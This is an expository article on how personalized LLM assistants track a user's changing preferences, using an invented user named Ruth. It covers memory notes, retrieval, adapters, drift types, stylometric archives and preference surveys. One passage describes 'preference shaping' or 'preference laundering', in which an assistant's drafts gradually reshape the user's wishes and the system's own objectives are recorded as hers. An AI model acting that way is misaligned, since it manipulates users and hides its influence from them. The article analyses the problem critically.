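# Keeping personalized assistants aligned as a user's preferences change over time

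## How an assistant represents its user, and how that picture goes out of date

A personalized assistant is a large language model, together with the software around it, that adapts its answers to one particular person. To do this, it uses a profile of that person, which may consist of stored notes, old documents, a summary, or trained weights. All of this comes from the past, but the user keeps changing. Here, an assistant is aligned with its user if it does what the user wants now, and a profile that was accurate a year ago may no longer help it do that.

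Ruth, an invented user, handled disputed claims at an insurance company for six years. Her e-mails there were long and formal, with a greeting, a paragraph of background, numbered points and a full signature. In March she becomes head of operations at a small haulage firm, where she writes two lines, often without a greeting. Her assistant has had access to her mailbox throughout, but she never tells it that her writing has changed. In May she asks it to tell a driver agency that Thursday won't work. It writes a draft that would have been good at the insurer, thanking Mr Hale for his message, restating the background, regretting the inconvenience and proposing three other dates. Ruth deletes all but one line.

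### Notes, retrieved documents and adapters

How badly an assistant misjudges its user, and how easily anyone can correct it, depends on where the user's profile is stored. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task shared by personalization methods as finding the most probable response given a request and the user's personal data. There are three main ways to give an assistant those data.

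The simplest way to represent a user is to place text about them in the prompt, the input that the model reads before it answers. A program, often itself a language model, writes short notes or a summary of past conversations. The system stores this text and places it before later requests. This part of the profile is called the memory. Ruth's memory might contain the line "Prefers formal, complete e-mails". Users can write some of the memory themselves. Some products also let them view and delete what the system has stored, according to *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025).

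A note like that does not weaken over time, and it carries no date, no occasion and no count of the e-mails behind it. Somebody who noticed the problem could fix it with one edit, but even that edit can lose information. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has merely asked the assistant to stop using. If the system never overwrites, the old and new notes sit side by side with nothing to show which is current. The paper proposes adding three fields to every claim: the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and its status (active, superseded or retracted).

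Retrieval leaves the old documents as they are and searches them for each request. A search program scores Ruth's past e-mails for similarity to her request and pastes the closest few, say four, into the prompt as examples. The model then writes in a similar style. Nobody has to decide in advance what to record, and new e-mails enter the archive as soon as she sends them.

Old e-mails are never removed from the archive. Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 e-mails from the insurer and 600 from the haulage firm, and the search is equally likely to pick any of them. Then all four examples come from the old job almost nine times in ten. At fifteen e-mails a working day, e-mails in the new style would take nearly six years to fill half the archive. Real searches do somewhat better by accident, because an e-mail about lorries resembles other e-mails about lorries, but an e-mail declining a meeting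 reads much the same in any trade. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the general weakness as "weak recency signals" and adds that a growing history takes more and more resources to store and search.

The third way is to train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on each user's data while the main model stays fixed. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. In the usual form, called LoRA, a layer that multiplies its input by a large matrix W multiplies it by W + sBA instead, where A and B are thin matrices and s is a scaling constant. Training adjusts only A and B, so that when the model is given an input from Ruth's history, it assigns a higher probability to what she wrote in response. Where the history is plain text without inputs, the model is trained to predict her next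 word. An adapter is typically under one percent of the size of the main model, but it can still contain millions of weights. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses a configuration with 4.19 million per user for comparison. According to Sampson and Bogen, companies more often train a model for a whole field or group of customers than for one individual.

An adapter fitted in January applies the same weights to every request until someone trains it again, so its picture of the user doesn't change. It is also the hardest kind of profile to correct. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) observe in *Some Memories Must Fade* that the operator of a text store can add, update and delete entries, but can't edit weights this way. The adapter has no line about formal e-mails to delete. Further training on the new e-mails changes shared weights, so it can damage what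 is still accurate, such as Ruth's vocabulary or the names of her regular contacts. Starting over with only the new e-mails avoids this but leaves little to learn from, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists scarce data and overfitting among the practical limits of training for one user. When the provider replaces the main model, it also has to adapt the adapters to the new one.

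Tan and colleagues nevertheless present the adapter as helping with "behavior shift", by which they mean a request that resembles little in the user's history, so that retrieval returns irrelevant examples. Ruth's problem is different, because her history contains hundreds of close matches for her request, but they are in the wrong style.

Products can combine all of these methods. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, expects hybrids to work best, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable preferences. One profile may therefore contain parts of different ages. Ruth could correct the note in the assistant's memory and still get long drafts, because the adapter and the retrieved examples still lead the assistant to write them.

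### Kinds of change

Departures from the record are not all the same sort of change, so refreshing everything quickly is not the obvious answer. The standard vocabulary for telling them apart comes from research on learning from data streams. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) treats each observation as a draw from some underlying source. Drift is a change in that source, while noise is an odd draw from a source that has stayed the same. Žliobaitė's example is a woman reading the news, who develops a sudden new interest when she is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand and a slowly growing one when she plans to buy a flat.

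For an assistant the useful distinctions are these, with Ruth as the case:

| Kind | What happens | In Ruth's mailbox | What the profile should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drift | A new preference replaces the old one at one moment, the changepoint | Short e-mails from the first week of the new job | Adopt the new value and mark the old one as superseded |
| Gradual drift | Old and new alternate, and the new one wins out over time | Greetings disappear with one contact after another | Move with the accumulating evidence |
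| Recurring change | An earlier preference comes back, on no fixed schedule | Everything turns long and careful before an audit | Keep the old value within reach |
| Context switch | Two preferences are both current and apply in different situations | Blunt to drivers, formal to the tax office | Record where each applies |
| Passing mood | Behaviour departs for a few hours and returns | One furious afternoon of one-word replies | Stay as it is |
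| One-off request | The user asks for an exception | "Make this one sound like a lawyer" | Comply once, then stay as it is |

Only lasting changes count as drift. Preference drift is a lasting change in what Ruth wants, and style drift is a lasting change in how she writes that isn't due to a change of topic. Some distinctions in the table depend on what the assistant can see. The return of long e-mails looks like a context switch if the assistant knows about the audit. Otherwise, Ruth seems to have gone back to her old ways for no reason.

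A single message often has several possible explanations. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, imagine a user with a recorded liking for detailed technical explanations who then says they now want short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want summaries for brief team meetings but not for design reviews, or may have been sarcastic after an overlong answer. The message alone isn't enough to tell which. Time helps, but unevenly. Žliobaitė notes that the start of a gradual drift is easily mistaken for noise, because the first few instances of the new behaviour are rare by definition.

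Context switches are a separate problem, because the old preference still holds. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with pairs of cases that share the same request and the same valid preference but are set in different circumstances. An assistant should apply the preference in one and leave it aside in the other. If an assistant deleted Ruth's preference for a formal style because she is blunt with drivers, it would write her next letter to the tax office in the wrong style.

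Other preferences end without any contrary evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of interests tied to a trip or a purchase, which may lapse once the occasion has passed. An assistant could attach expiry dates to such preferences, but it would need to know which dates to use. In the artificial histories that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh constructed, a stable fact such as a profession remains valid for 90 days to ten years, and a transient one such as today's lunch for one to ten days. They add that the same type of information can last for one user and pass quickly for another, so the type alone is not enough to set the date. Only measurements of real people over time can show how often they change.

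### What the record is evidence of

So far, "preference" has covered three kinds of things, and Ruth's e-mails show much more about some than others. The first is her own style, or how she writes without help. The second is her taste in text that someone else writes for her, whether a draft to send under her name or an explanation for her to read. The third is everything else she may want from an assistant, such as which hotels it suggests, which topics it avoids, and whether it asks before sending.

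Researchers often treat a person's writing style as if it showed what that person likes. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), for example, defines its task as inferring a user's "writing style preferences" from texts the user has written, and takes the user's own text as the correct answer. That is a reasonable start for drafts in Ruth's name, but what she writes also reflects the time she had, her skill, the recipient and her employer's rules. Her long e-mails at the insurer may have been company policy, and she may have hated them. People also don't always want a machine to write as they do. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment where people wrote a paragraph, edited an AI version of it, and then chose which of the two better communicated their opinion. That choice makes sense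 only because a person can write one way and prefer to be represented by something else.

Ruth's own writing style is even weaker evidence of what she wants in text that she reads. A manager who sends two-line e-mails may want a two-page explanation of a new customs rule because she has no time to look it up. Ruth's reactions to earlier explanations would be better evidence, but still imperfect, since she may leave a draft unedited because she liked it or because she was in a hurry.

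In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call one group of the remaining wishes interaction preferences: how an assistant communicates, how much it explains, when it acts on its own and how it asks for missing information. People seldom state these preferences, and their writing style doesn't reveal them. They show them by correcting the assistant or by accepting a shortcut without objecting. The preferences can also differ between work and home. Someone might let an assistant act freely at work but insist on approving every message to family. If the assistant then sends one message too early, that person may change the rule at work too.

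The three are connected, though. A new job can change how Ruth writes, what she wants to read and how much she delegates, so a change in one is a reason to recheck the others, but not enough reason to rewrite them.

### Three errors

Lu and colleagues offer a compact way to think about what should happen when new evidence arrives. Call the user's present, unobservable preference z, the previous one z′, and the newest observation o. With a finite list of possible preferences, their rule for updating the assistant's estimate is:

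new estimate of z ∝ p(o | z) × Σ p(z | z′) × old estimate of z′

The sum runs over all values of z′. The term p(o | z) is how well preference z explains observation o, and p(z | z′) is how likely the user is to have moved from preference z′ to z in the meantime. HabitusMem does not calculate these quantities. Its designers use the rule as a guide to what a good memory should record, and it is still useful for seeing where things go wrong.

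Suppose the assistant starts out certain that Ruth prefers formal e-mails, and that she writes a short one nine times in ten if she has switched to a blunt style and one time in ten if she has not. If the assistant allows a 1 percent chance that she has switched, one short e-mail raises the estimate to about 8 percent, a second to 45 percent and a third to 88 percent. If it allows no chance of a switch, no number of short e-mails will change the estimate. It then serves a stale preference, one that remains in the profile although the user no longer holds it. If the history contains evidence of the change and the assistant still answers from the old value, the error is an update failure.

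Such a failure can look like good recall. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on wants direct frameworks without ever saying so. Her latest explicit statement is now outdated. An assistant that retrieves it and relies on it will misjudge what she wants, because the evidence of the change is in the news about her job.

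If the assistant instead allows a 20 percent chance of a switch, a single short e-mail raises its estimate to 69 percent. It then overreacts to noise, treating Ruth's angry afternoon as a lasting change. The risk is greater than this calculation suggests, because it counts each e-mail as separate evidence, and ten curt replies written in the same bad mood are closer to a single observation. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from by arguing that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as risk tolerance, properly vary with the situation. That seems right as far as it goes, but the assistant still has to work out which are which. Kim and Kim regard telling real change from passing noise as the central challenge. An assistant that reacts less to noise tends to miss more real changes, and vice versa, unless it gets better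 evidence. It can do so by asking the user, for instance, though answering questions also takes the user's time.

The remaining error is different because it comes from the assistant's own output, which the updating rule leaves out. In the rule, observations depend only on what the user wants, and what she wants depends only on what she wanted before. Suppose Ruth is too busy to cut the assistant's long drafts and starts sending them as they are. Her sent folder fills with formal e-mails from the new job, dated this month and addressed to the right people. Retrieval finds them, the next adapter trains on them, and the profile now has new evidence that she likes formal e-mails.

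Ruth may still prefer two lines but have given up correcting the drafts, in which case the assistant is treating its own output as evidence of what she wants. This is lock-in, where the assistant's picture of the past user limits what the present user gets. Or she may really come to like the long drafts, or begin to write that way herself. The assistant has then caused a change that it goes on to record as hers, which is preference shaping. Gârbacea calls it "preference laundering" when this shaping encodes a system's own objectives in the user's wishes through long use.

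Comparing the profile with what the user now wants can, in principle, reveal a stale preference or an overreaction. It will not reveal preference shaping, because by then the profile matches what the user wants. Detecting preference shaping requires knowing what Ruth would have come to want without the assistant, or at least taking the assistant away and checking whether its effect on her writing or views persists.

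## Dated archives of people's writing: how fast style changes

Forums, mailing lists, review sites and Wikipedia keep dated copies of what their members wrote, in some cases for two decades. Researchers can compare a person's early and later texts without having planned a study in advance, which makes it easier to learn how quickly a profile of someone's writing goes out of date. These archives cover only one of the three things a profile may describe, which is how the person writes. They contain nothing about what that person would like a machine to write for them.

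### Putting numbers on style

A measure of style is meant to capture preferences that recur whatever the subject, such as writing "could not find the right carer" rather than "was at a loss to find a suitable attendant". The oldest method counts function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "but" and "which", because every text needs them and few people choose them on purpose. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on set topics. When choosing which of two students wrote a text, a program using only 60 function words was right 81.5 percent of the time. With 50 function words and eight punctuation marks, it was right 88.1 percent of the time.

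Other measures count patterns of syntax, such as how often a conjunction, an adjective and a noun follow one another. The newer alternative is a learned style embedding. Developers train a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar numbers and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. They don't have to define style, but the network will use anything that separates authors, including what they write about. In an experiment that Wang reports, Wegmann and colleagues trained such a network on Reddit comments. It scored 0.79 at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers drew the different authors from the same conversation, so that subject matter no longer helped, the score fell to 0.58. Some later embeddings reduce this problem by training on artificial texts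 that say the same thing in different styles.

Most archive studies use these measures indirectly, reporting how well a program still recognizes a writer rather than how much the writer's measurements have changed. The usual task is authorship verification, in which the program decides from style whether the same person wrote two texts. If it does this well for texts from the same year but badly for texts ten years apart, and nothing else differs, then the writers' style must have changed in between.

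The fall in recognition does not measure the size of that change, because recognition also depends on how distinctive a writer is, how long the texts are and how good the program is. Suppose two people's styles change equally over five years. One writes much like thousands of others, so a small change is enough for the program to confuse her with someone else. The other has peculiar punctuation and nobody else writes much like him, so the program still recognizes him.

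The most common score, F1, combines the share of the program's "same author" answers that are correct with the share of real same-author pairs that it finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1, but a program that always answers "same author" gets 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs.

### Recognition after one, two and ten years

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, trained a language model to judge whether two texts had the same author. They tested it on pairs of forum posts, reviews and stories that members of a German fan-fiction site published between 2004 and 2025. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by the time between the texts, from under a year to nine or ten years. Pairs by different authors had the same time gaps as pairs by one author, so the model could not use the gap as a clue. To limit clues from subject matter, two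 forum posts by one author had to come from different threads, and two reviews had to concern different stories.

When a model judged whether two reviews had the same author, its F1 score fell from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for those written nine to ten years apart. If it wrongly matched one in ten different-author pairs throughout, the share of true matches it found fell from 90 percent to 58 percent. For stories and forum posts, F1 started lower and fell by only about 0.08. A large part of the decline came right after the first year.

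Each review score is based on only 446 pairs, so individual changes along the curve may be due to chance, but the downward trend is statistically significant in all three genres. To get enough pairs, Kiefer and colleagues sampled from all the writers in each genre, not just those held out for testing. The model may therefore have been trained on some of these writers' work, which would raise its scores.

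An early drop also appears in English. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit comments, e-mails to public mailing lists, and Wikipedia articles and discussion pages. They fitted a statistical model of style to each writer's first 50 texts, tuned it on the next ten, then measured the probability it gave the true author, among all the candidates, for each later text. That probability fell sharply within 24 months on Reddit and the mailing lists. The pattern was similar for Wikipedia articles, but the probability fell only a little for the discussion pages, where the model did poorly from the start. The same writers appear in every time window, so a changing mix of people can't explain the declines.

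In both studies, recognition tends to fall most where it starts out high (reviews, mailing lists) and least where it starts out low (forum posts, Wikipedia discussion pages). This probably has more to do with the test than with the writers. If a program can hardly recognize someone today, its accuracy can't fall much further in ten years, as Kiefer and colleagues acknowledge for their own genres. We therefore can't conclude from these results that people's style changes faster in reviews than in forum posts.

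The early drop also doesn't necessarily mean that people change fastest in the first year or two. Texts from the same few months often share a temporary enthusiasm, mood or long-running argument. A person who writes about one television series all spring and another all autumn may look like a partly different writer without any lasting change in style. Averaging over many people can also hide sudden changes. If every writer changed abruptly, but each at a different time, the average would still slope down smoothly. Ruth's e-mails changed in her first week at the haulage firm, but that jump would be invisible in an average over thousands of people.

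Novelists stay recognizable for longer. Cafiero and colleagues compared works by six nineteenth-century French novelists. Wang reports that their program confirmed the author with an average probability of 0.949 for works published at most a year apart and 0.811 for works fifteen years apart. Matching a late work to an early one was slightly easier than the reverse. Six novelists are not many, and people may choose their words more deliberately in a novel than in a forum post. But a study of scientific papers had a similar result. Halvani and colleagues tried twelve verification methods on pairs of papers written an average of 15.6 years apart, and the best method scored 0.792 on a measure close to plain accuracy. So a good deal of a person's style can survive fifteen years, at least in formal writing.

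### A new style or an additional one

Yadav and colleagues considered three explanations for why a writer becomes harder to recognize, and an assistant would need to respond differently to each. If the writer has become less consistent, the assistant should rely less on any profile of their style. If they have added another way of writing, the profile needs an addition. If they have moved to a new style, the old profile needs replacing.

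To tell these apart, the researchers described each writer as a mixture of clusters in the space of style embeddings:

p(text) = Σ πₖ · N(text; μₖ, Σₖ)

The outer sum runs over the writer's clusters. Each has a share πₖ of the texts, a centre μₖ, and a spread Σₖ. Someone who always writes the same way needs only one cluster, but the method allows up to seven for people with several distinct ways of writing. The researchers cut every history into windows of half a year to two and a half years, fitted a separate mixture to each window, and checked how well each mixture predicted texts from its own window and from all the others.

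The mixtures predicted unseen texts from their own window about as well late in a history as early on, which is evidence against writers becoming less consistent. The average number of clusters barely changed, so writers did not seem to be adding styles. But the cluster centres of two windows lay further apart the more time separated the windows, and this shift mattered more than any change in spread. Yadav and colleagues conclude that people move to a new style about as complex as the old one.

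That is the best reading of their data, but the second explanation is still possible. In the version with half-year windows, a writer could qualify with fifteen texts, and the method trained on 60 percent of them, or nine. In a separate check, the number of clusters it detected kept rising until it had about twenty training texts. With nine, it could easily miss an added style. The average could also stay flat if some people gained a style while others lost one.

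A harder problem is that counting clusters cannot show whether a style that disappears from someone's texts is gone or the person has had no occasion to use it. If Ruth went back to the insurer, she might write long e-mails again on her first morning. An archive records what people wrote in the situations they were in, so someone who has moved to another community looks the same as someone whose style has changed permanently.

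Klaussner and Vogel's work on 22 American authors, again as Wang reports it, suggests that at least some of the change in style has a consistent direction. They predicted a work's year of publication from its syntax with a typical error of 4.4 to 5.9 years, which would not be possible if style changed without direction. But an error of around five years also means that one year's change is small compared with the ordinary differences between works. The prediction held for the authors they had fitted it to and for close contemporaries but became much worse for others, so writers' styles do not all change in the same way.

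### How far the words themselves move

Kim and Kim come closer to measuring the size of the change. Before testing their method for updating profiles, they checked whether the histories they wanted to use changed at all. They divided the scientific abstracts or product reviews of each user into five consecutive periods and compared the frequencies of function words in the first period with those in later ones. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each of two frequency distributions P and Q with their average M:

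JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The result is zero if the two periods use words in exactly the same proportions and grows as they diverge. Since two handfuls of texts by one person always differ a little, the researchers also computed the divergence for random splits of the same person's texts. These are the results for the dimensions they measured in this way:

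| What they compared | Random split | First and second period | First and fifth period | Fifth period relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts: function words | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 2.79 times |
| Abstracts: keywords | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.338 | 1.86 times |
| Abstracts: word pairs | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 2.04 times |
| Reviews: function words | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 4.33 times |
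| Reviews: word pairs | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 2.42 times |
| Reviews: star ratings | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 2.69 times |

(The ratios come from unrounded values.)

Keywords change far more than function words in absolute terms. Function words have the highest ratios because people use words like "the" and "of" at nearly the same rate all their lives, so even a small absolute change is a large multiple of the baseline.

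The ratios also slightly overstate lasting change, because the baseline uses random splits that mix texts from all five periods. Any passing phase, such as two years of reviewing only camera equipment, will make two periods differ more than two random halves, even if the person later returns to their old habits. The increase from the second period to the fifth is better evidence of lasting change, and it appears in every row. For function words, it is roughly half of the total difference above the baseline.

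Kim and Kim sorted each user's texts by date and split them into five periods. A period may be one year for one person and six for another, so the results don't give a yearly rate of change. Kim and Kim also caution that a difference over time is not necessarily a change in preference.

### The same person in different places

Keeping a profile current is harder because style depends on more than the date. People write in several ways at once, and differences between situations can be as large as differences between years. Yadav and colleagues looked for the number of clusters that best described each of 40,000 writers. They found that 79 percent of the writers needed at least two clusters, and 18 percent needed five or more.

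Some of this clearly comes from where people write. Reddit users who posted in only a few communities were easy to recognize. The model gave the true author a probability near 0.85, but this dropped quickly for users who posted in more communities. On Wikipedia, the people whose articles were most recognizable were the least recognizable on discussion pages. An assistant that learned someone's style from their reports could therefore be badly wrong about their chat messages, even if the reports were consistent over a long period. Who people are writing to seems to matter less. In 956 exchanges on mailing lists, people who answered an e-mail did not noticeably take on the sender's style.

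The German fan-fiction writers' style also varied with genre. When Kiefer and colleagues plotted each author's counts of words, punctuation and parts of speech, the points grouped by genre more than by author. Pairs of function words, sequences of parts of speech and repeated exclamation marks were among the most stable features across genres, while text length and many short strings of letters were among the least stable.

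In a version of the test with 500-word texts and training sets of equal size, F1 was 0.86 for two reviews by one author and 0.67 to 0.68 for texts from two different genres. Switching genre therefore reduced recognition roughly as much as ten years of reviewing did, but part of the drop comes from the small training sets, and a program that always answers "same author" would also score 0.67.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset called Chameleon, which contains three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community. The paper reports that about 74 percent of the variance lies within persons and 26 percent between them. If this were true of style, an assistant would learn more from knowing where a user is writing than from knowing who the user is.

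Harry and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as though it had written each post, so the figure reflects scores on 26 scales, such as neuroticism, respect for tradition and willingness to gamble, rather than style. A post in a forum about suicide will score high on neuroticism partly because of its subject. The dataset also compares communities, not changes over time.

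The number itself is doubtful as well. The researchers define the share that lies between persons as

Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

and call all the rest "state". Any error in the scores therefore counts as an effect of context, and there seems to be a lot of error. They prepared the evidence for the questionnaires in two ways, once with word lists and once with a language model. If both methods worked, they should give similar scores for the same post on the same scale, but the average correlation was 0.06. Whole profiles across the 26 scales agreed much better, at 0.71. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Nearly everyone's posts suggest more kindness than appetite for gambling, so two profiles can have similar shapes even if neither captures anything particular to the writer.

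Then there is the effect of having only three posts per person. Suppose the scores were pure noise. The averages of three posts would still differ from person to person, with a third of the variance of single posts, and a calculation that took those differences as real would put the share between persons at

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25 percent

The published between-person share is 26 percent. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that small samples inflate this figure, and infer that the true within-person share may be higher than 74 percent. They also argue that noise would have produced more varied results across the 26 scales. But with 1,667 people, noise would give close to 25 percent on every scale.

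In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) reanalyzed the same data, correcting for this bias. For the five main personality traits, the share of variation due to differences between people fell to about 1 percent. The other 99 percent combines context and error, which can't be separated. The broader idea that behaviour varies more within people than between them has better support in older psychological research. Harry and colleagues summarize that research as attributing 20 to 40 percent of the variation to differences between people. For writing style, the more reliable evidence is the cluster counts and genre comparisons, which show that context matters a great deal but don't give a percentage.

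### Other reasons why recognition falls

A falling curve might reflect a change in context rather than in style, and context is closely tied to subject matter. Even the use of function words depends somewhat on topic. Wang describes a study of newspaper articles by two Greek journalists in which the use of four of ten frequent function words varied with whether the article was about culture or politics.

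Yadav and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting their models on some of a person's Reddit communities and testing them on others. The models ranked the true author among the eight most likely candidates for 68 percent of the texts, compared with 75 percent when the researchers mixed the communities. Most of the signal therefore remains when the subject and audience change. But the researchers did not repeat the test across years. People have far more time to change subjects over that span, so topic could account for more of the decline over time than this result suggests.

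Style can be measured with less interference from topic. When the study of Greek journalists used only 22 features that did not depend on topic, its program could no longer tell culture from politics, but it still identified the right journalist 93 percent of the time, down from 96. Curves over ten years would be more convincing if they used features that had passed such a test.

A person's old texts also grow less like their new ones when the language as a whole changes, for example when everybody drops a phrase. The equal time gaps in the German study don't remove this effect, because they only keep the program from using age as a clue. Klaussner and Vogel's success with close contemporaries suggests that writers of one generation share some of the change in style. To separate shared change from personal change, a study would have to compare each writer's change with the average change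 of similar people over the same years. If the whole haulage trade gives up greetings, the assistant's provider can update the main model once, whereas a change in Ruth's own habits requires an update to her profile.

Kiefer and colleagues looked for an effect of chatbots by dividing the archive into four periods, the last running from 2023 to 2025. They found no consistent drop in recognition in that last period, and forum posts were easier to attribute then than in any earlier period, with an F1 of 0.74. However, the texts aren't labeled for AI use, and the researchers note that fan-fiction writers may be especially wary of AI.

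The test shows that people on the site still write differently from one another, but not whether they write differently than they did before. Both texts in a pair came from the same period and were at most three years apart, so someone whose style changed abruptly when they began using a chatbot in early 2023, and then stayed the same, would count as stable. Experiments comparing writing with and without AI help are a better way to measure such changes.

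The results also depend on whose writing is in the archive. Only someone who stayed on the site for nine years can have written two reviews nine years apart. Yadav and colleagues required at least 100 texts per person, and Kim and Kim included only researchers with more than 500 publications and shoppers with more than 300 reviews. Researchers with that many publications don't write every abstract alone, so some of the change in their abstracts may come from working with different co-authors.

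Such selection could bias the estimates in either direction. People with settled habits may be more likely to stay, which would make style look too stable. But a fan-fiction site probably attracts many teenagers, whose writing may change faster than that of adults at work.

Minimum text lengths hide a shift to very short messages, which an assistant would need to notice. Kiefer and colleagues dropped texts under 50 words, and Yadav and colleagues dropped those under 100. If Ruth's mailbox had been part of either archive, her two-line e-mails from the haulage firm would have been excluded, and she would have appeared to write long, formal messages and then stop writing.

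Finally, sites have their own rules and habits, which change over the years. A mailing list may adopt a convention for quoting earlier messages, and Wikipedia's editors enforce a house style that leaves little room for personal quirks. Writing on Wikipedia may therefore stay stable because the rules do, and style across a whole forum may shift because of a new moderator. None of the archives covers the same people on several platforms over the same years, which would be the most direct way to separate a site's influence from a person's own development.

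### The range of rates

The remaining estimates vary widely. For the German reviewers, the first and last groups of reviews were about nine years apart, so F1 fell by a little over 0.02 per year on average. For the writers of stories and forum posts, it fell by a little under 0.01 per year. For the French novelists, the program's average probability fell by about 0.01 per year, but that scale is not interchangeable with F1. At the slower rates, a ten-year-old profile of someone's style could still describe much of how they write.

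Accuracy falls fastest on Reddit and the mailing lists, with a steep drop within two years. It also drops sharply on the German site after the first year, so a constant yearly rate would understate how soon a profile begins to lose accuracy. Part of that early loss is probably due to a change of subject or setting.

The archives do not show that a typical writer's style changes within weeks, but all these figures are averages, so one person's style could still change suddenly. For informal writing, it is reasonable to start doubting a style profile after a year or two if nothing else has happened, or within the same week if the person starts a new job.

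## Repeated surveys: how fast stated preferences change

Researchers can ask people what they want from an assistant, which old texts don't show, and ask the same people again later to see how often their answers change. Li and colleagues did this for 13 weeks to set a realistic rate of change for the simulated users in their benchmark, HorizonBench.

### A panel of 160 people

The 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, from strong dislike or no importance to strong liking or great importance. Of these, 24 were about concrete things, such as spicy food, crowded places, hard exercise and times of day. The other 28 were about broader matters, such as risk, planning, competition and making sacrifices to help others.

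At each survey, participants also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks. They picked six of their preferences that this event might affect and rated those too. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points in either direction, such as from 6, a clear liking, to 3, a mild dislike.

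By this rule, 17.5 percent of 470 events changed preferences, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.2 to 21.9 percent. The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be before it counts:

| Smallest move counted | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
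| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

There is no natural cutoff for how large a change must be to count. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, so the average change of 3.64 points is large partly because it excludes changes of less than three points.

Suppose someone has four such events over a few months, and each has a 17.5 percent chance of changing their preferences, whatever happened with the others. The chance that at least one does so is

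1 − 0.825⁴ ≈ 54 percent

At the two ends of the confidence interval, 43 and 63 percent of people would change at least once in four events. But events in one person's life are probably not independent, because some people's ratings move more than others'. If half the participants never changed and the other half changed after 35 percent of events, the average would still be 17.5 percent, but only 41 percent would change at least once in four events. An assistant would then need to check half its users' profiles often and the rest hardly at all.

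### Why people give two different answers

If Ruth rates long explanations 6 in March and 3 in April, she may have changed her mind for good. Or she may want the same thing as before but have marked the scale differently, which is test-retest noise. It is also possible that she never had a settled view and made one up each time from whatever came to mind.

Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, 2022) gave 416 people the same 100-item personality questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart, to measure the noise in their answers. They assumed that personality hardly changes in two weeks, so nearly all disagreement between the two sets of answers should be noise. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation between the two sets, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else. The median correlation for single items was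 0.65, and the lowest was 0.39. The median rose to 0.81 for scales that averaged four items, because errors in different answers partly cancel out. An assistant that asks one question once therefore gets rather poor evidence.

Henry and colleagues also cite earlier results for other intervals. In one study, the median correlation for single items was about 0.70 after a day and 0.63 after four weeks. In another, which used a different questionnaire, the mean was 0.56 after seven months. If the two studies are comparable, about two thirds of the disagreement seen after seven months is already present after one day.

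Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes people as often constructing their preferences when asked about them, rather than merely revealing them. The main evidence is that two ways of asking often give different answers when they should give the same one. In the best-known case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then demand a higher price to sell the second bet. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the way people are asked changes which option ranks higher. People may also change their preferences while making a decision, according to research that Simon (2008) reviews.

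A survey that repeats the same question can miss this. If the wording pushes Ruth towards "6" in March, it will probably do the same in April, and her preference will look stable. Assistants collect evidence from sources such as direct questions, choices between two drafts, edits and silence. Ruth might say she likes thorough explanations and then pick the shorter draft every time. An assistant that compared her statement from March with her choices in April could record a change of preference when only the way of asking had changed.

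Lasting change is easiest to recognize with several later measurements and a comparison group. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) has both, using an Italian household survey that asked people how they would trade money now against money later. In the weeks after the 2009 earthquake, respondents in the affected area gave much less patient answers than respondents interviewed earlier that year. Their answers were still less patient in 2011 and 2013, and the difference also appeared in a comparison with people elsewhere who had not been through the earthquake. The 2020 survey suggests the same, but too few of the affected respondents remained to be sure.

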